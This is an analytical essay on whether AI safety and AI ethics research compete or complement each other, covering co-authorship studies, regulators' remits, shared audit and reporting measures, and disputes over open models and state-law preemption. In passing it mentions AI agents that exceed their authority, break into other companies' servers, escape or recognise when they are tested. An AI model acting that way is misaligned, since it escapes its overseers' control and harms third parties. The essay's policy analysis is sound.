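Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, studied who writes papers with whom. They began with 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025, then used keywords and a language model to pick out 6,442 about safety or ethics. The two fields were almost the same size, with 2,874 papers matching only safety keywords, 2,959 matching only ethics keywords, and 609 matching both.

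Among authors with at least two papers, 83.1 percent of collaborations stayed within one field. If specialists had chosen partners at random, the figure would have been about 51 percent. But half of these authors had a mixed record, and the 83.1 percent seems to leave them out. Roytburg and Miller also report that 73.5 percent of safety researchers' collaborations, and 68.2 percent of ethics researchers', were within their own field. For every 100 collaborations between the fields, this implies about 277 within safety and 214 within ethics, and

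(277 + 214) ÷ (277 + 214 + 100) = 83.1 percent.

The three figures are therefore consistent if collaborations involving authors with mixed records aren't counted. Specialists in one field rarely write with specialists in the other, but the fields as a whole are probably less isolated than the headline figure suggests. However, a single stray keyword was enough to give someone a mixed record.

Roytburg and Miller also say in their summary that 5 percent of papers account for more than 85 percent of the connections between the fields. In their detailed results, they count authors instead of papers. The best-connected 5 percent of authors were on 88.1 percent of the shortest chains of co-authors between a safety researcher and an ethics researcher. But when they shuffled the field labels at random, the figure was still 86.4 percent, so nearly all of this concentration would exist in any network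 where a few people have many co-authors. Their measure of distance is better evidence of a divide. Only 16.9 percent of pairs from different fields were within five steps of each other, compared with 21.5 percent when the labels were random.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh had a language model score 3,555 AI safety and AI ethics papers from 1 to 4 on how seriously each engaged with the other field, and on how far it combined the two fields' concerns. The model gave 95.4 percent of the papers low scores on both. The low-scoring papers that mentioned the other field in passing made up 34 percent of all safety papers and 21 percent of all ethics papers. Only 32 papers, under 1 percent, rejected the other field's position outright, and 26 of those came from ethics. The scores are rough, since the researchers' own scores at first agreed only modestly with the model's. Agreement improved partly because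 the researchers changed some of their scores after reading the model's reasons.

Researchers in the two fields seldom write papers together, but that doesn't show that the fields compete for resources. Evidence of competition would be researchers, grants or university posts that went to alignment and would otherwise have gone to bias, and neither study tracks these. Having different funders and conferences could reduce competition. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh are more concerned that each field reinvents the other's tools and that problems involving both fields get overlooked.

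### The time of legislators and officials

The best support for the distraction claim is what institutions have done. Britain's AI Security Institute dropped bias from its remit and kept alignment, while the drafters of the EU's code of practice kept loss of control on the list of required risks and moved discrimination off it. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* cites an argument by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues that influential governance agendas can make documented harms less visible, and removing bias from a remit or a list may well do that.

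But alignment didn't have to displace bias in either case. An institute that studies both cybercrime and alignment could have kept a team on bias, and the EU could have added bias to its list as a fifth risk. Some legislatures have also dealt with both problems within a short time. Illinois's ban on discriminatory AI in employment took effect in January 2026, six months before the governor signed the state's audit law for frontier models.

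Arvind Narayanan, who co-wrote *AI as Normal Technology*, used to make the distraction argument but has since said publicly that he was wrong. He also doesn't think public policy has borne it out, and cites Biden's executive order as a case where each coalition benefited from the other. Some safety advocates now have the opposite complaint, that disputes about bias have made the Trump administration suspicious of anything called "safety". The administration did remove the word from the American AI Safety Institute's name in June 2025, but it kept the institute testing frontier models, so the practical damage is hard to see.

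### Measures that could serve both aims

There are also reasons to expect work on one problem to help with the other. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues, much as Kasirzadeh does, that present harms can make other existential risks worse. It proposes ways this could happen but leaves estimates of their likelihood to later research. Shared measures have a simpler justification, since regulators need similar powers to find out about either problem. The information they would have to collect is different:

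| Measure | Record needed for misalignment | Record needed for bias |
|---|---|---|
| Incident reporting | What the agent had permission to do, what it did, and how long it took anyone to notice | How many people the system assessed, and its decisions and errors by group |
| Outside audits | Which safeguards were on, and whether the model recognised the test | Selection and error rates by group, and how many people's group is unknown |
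| Documentation | What training rewarded, and known failures to follow instructions | Where the outcome data came from, and which groups and fairness measure the developer chose |
| Researcher access | Full logs of agents' actions, and the model's activations | Results of thousands of matched test cases, and real decisions by group |
| Whistleblower protection | Internal incidents, and warnings that managers ignored | Audit results that the company never published |

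Incident reporting is the hardest of these to share. A company knows that something has gone wrong when an agent breaks into another company's servers, but no single rejected application is an incident. A system for both problems would need a second trigger based on patterns, such as an error rate much higher for one group over several months. Amsterdam's welfare pilot could have met that test. The deadlines would also have to differ, because a 72-hour limit makes sense for an escaped agent, but auditors may need months of decisions to detect bias.

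The two priorities can share rules for outside auditors more easily than they can share the audits themselves. Auditors need to be independent whatever the subject, and California's new register of them isn't limited to one kind of risk. But the tests have little in common. A hiring model with equal selection rates could still exceed its authority when given access to a company's email. Ethics researchers have a lot of experience with bias audits, but they seldom bring it to joint work. Among the papers that Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh classed as properly combining the fields, 13 of the 38 from safety discussed public oversight and enforcement, compared with 1 of the 21 from ethics.

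Documentation is the best existing example of a shared tool. In 2019, Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed "model cards", short documents that report how well a model works for different groups of people. Frontier developers now publish much longer "system cards", which also cover dangerous capabilities and misaligned behaviour. Mitchell criticised the 2023 pause letter, yet safety researchers rely on a format she helped create. A developer's document is not enough for bias, though. Employers add their own instructions, which made a large difference in Karvonen and Marks' tests, so employers would need to keep records too.

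Researchers need legal protection as well as technical access. Testing for bias can mean sending a model thousands of applications from invented people, and testing for misalignment can mean trying to provoke an attack. A company could treat either as a breach of its terms of use. In March 2024, more than 350 people signed an open letter asking AI companies not to sue or ban researchers who test their systems in good faith. That promise would help both fields, but it wouldn't give researchers access to activations, internal logs or records of real hiring decisions. Sharing hiring records would also require strong privacy rules because they include applicants' race and sex.

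Whether a whistleblower law helps with both alignment and bias depends on which reports it protects. The special protection for safety staff in California's SB 53 doesn't cover reports of discrimination. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a broader bill that senators from both parties introduced in May 2025, would cover people who report a breach of federal law involving AI or a substantial danger to the public. Someone who found that a company was hiding a biased hiring model or an escaped AI agent could therefore use it.

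### Where the aims conflict

Laws that apply only above a certain amount of training computation miss most biased systems. Training Amsterdam's Smart Check took a tiny fraction of the computation used for any frontier model. A threshold low enough to cover it would also cover almost every statistical program in the country. This is a problem only if politicians pass a frontier law and then assume AI needs no further regulation. A government can avoid it by basing bias rules on how a system is used, as the EU does for hiring and credit, and applying the computation threshold only to frontier models.

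The conflict over open models is harder to avoid. When a developer releases a model for anyone to download, outside researchers can examine its activations and correct its biases without asking permission. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh quote researchers who think open models are likely essential protection against companies changing their strategy. But users can also remove the model's safeguards, and the developer can't take it back if someone later discovers a dangerous capability. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh conclude that the disagreement about centralised control still has no technical answers.

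As a compromise, developers could release some models in stages, first to independent researchers and later to everyone. This would suit a bias auditor who needs only a few weeks with the model, but it would be much less useful to a small company or a poor country that wants to avoid depending on a foreign developer. Open release doesn't always reduce bias, since anyone who can correct the bias in a downloaded model can also make it worse.

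Technical safeguards can conflict as well. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh cite research in which methods for reducing toxic language made models' predictions more biased against marginalised groups. They also cite a proof that it is harder to train a model both to resist attacks and to protect people's privacy than to do either alone. Researchers in the two fields seldom study such interactions together. None of the 59 papers that properly combined safety and ethics dealt with resistance to attacks, compared with about a fifth of the papers that stayed within one field. A regulator that required both kinds of safeguard would therefore have little research on whether they work together.

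The two priorities may conflict most seriously in legislative bargains, where one side can gain directly from the other's loss. Congress could pass a national law on frontier models and, in exchange for industry support, override state AI laws. Safety advocates might accept because one national standard could cover the few companies that build frontier models. Job applicants in Illinois could then lose their state's ban on discriminatory AI and get nothing in return. Advocates for equal treatment could make the opposite bargain, giving up California's law on frontier models to save Colorado's notice requirements.

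In December 2025, President Trump ordered officials to draft a proposal for a national law that would override conflicting state laws, except those on child safety, data centres and the states' own use of AI. The exceptions didn't include laws on frontier models or discrimination by private employers, so for now people concerned with alignment and people concerned with bias could both lose state laws they support.

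### Agreement without shared reasons

In *Beyond Near- and Long-Term* (2020), Prunkl and Whittlestone think that the usual labels for the two groups cause some of the hostility between them. They argue that "near-term" and "long-term" mix up four separate questions: how advanced the AI system is, how soon its effects will come, how certain they are, and how extreme they are. For example, the computer scientist Oren Etzioni replied to Nick Bostrom's warnings by using a survey of experts to argue that superhuman AI was not coming soon. But Bostrom's argument didn't depend on its coming soon. Prunkl and Whittlestone think Etzioni and Bostrom disagreed about whether it was important and useful to work on the problem now.

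Their four questions also show how much the two problems now overlap. The attack on Hugging Face was an alignment failure, but it involved existing systems and did immediate, documented damage. Biased lending also comes from existing systems, but its effects on a family's wealth could last for generations. People who care most about certainty therefore now have a reason to work on alignment, and those who care most about lasting effects have a reason to work on bias.

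Even people who disagree on all four questions can support the same law. Stix and Maas (2021), in *Bridging the Gap*, recommend an "incompletely theorized agreement", a term from constitutional law for an agreement on what to do without agreement on why. They think this is appropriate when a disagreement is unlikely to end soon and a shared practical problem is urgent. Their best-known example is the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. In AI policy, one person could support outside audits to protect job applicants and another could support them to catch AI agents that exceed their authority, without either having to accept the other's estimate of the probability of catastrophe.

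Stix and Maas also warn that if the two groups quarrel in public, officials may start treating both as interest groups instead of as experts. They support this with three cases from other technologies. A public dispute in 2003 divided nanotechnology researchers, which Stix and Maas argue reduced the researchers' influence over policy. Biologists who met at Asilomar in 1975 agreed on common standards for genetic engineering, and scientists who opposed missile defences helped bring about the 1972 treaty limiting them. Three selected cases can't establish a general rule, and the scientists who worked for the treaty already agreed on their policy goals. The warning is still plausible, since officials who want to avoid regulating AI can cite either group against the other.

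An agreement without shared reasons works best for powers that both groups need, such as access to records and protection for employees. It helps much less with open models, where people want opposite things, or with a budget too small for both. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also caution that cooperation can weaken good proposals, and that direct criticism sometimes achieves more. The most valuable agreement might be a narrow one, in which each group promises not to support any bill that overrides the laws the other depends on. Both would give up some bargaining power in Congress, but neither would have to change its mind about which problem matters more.
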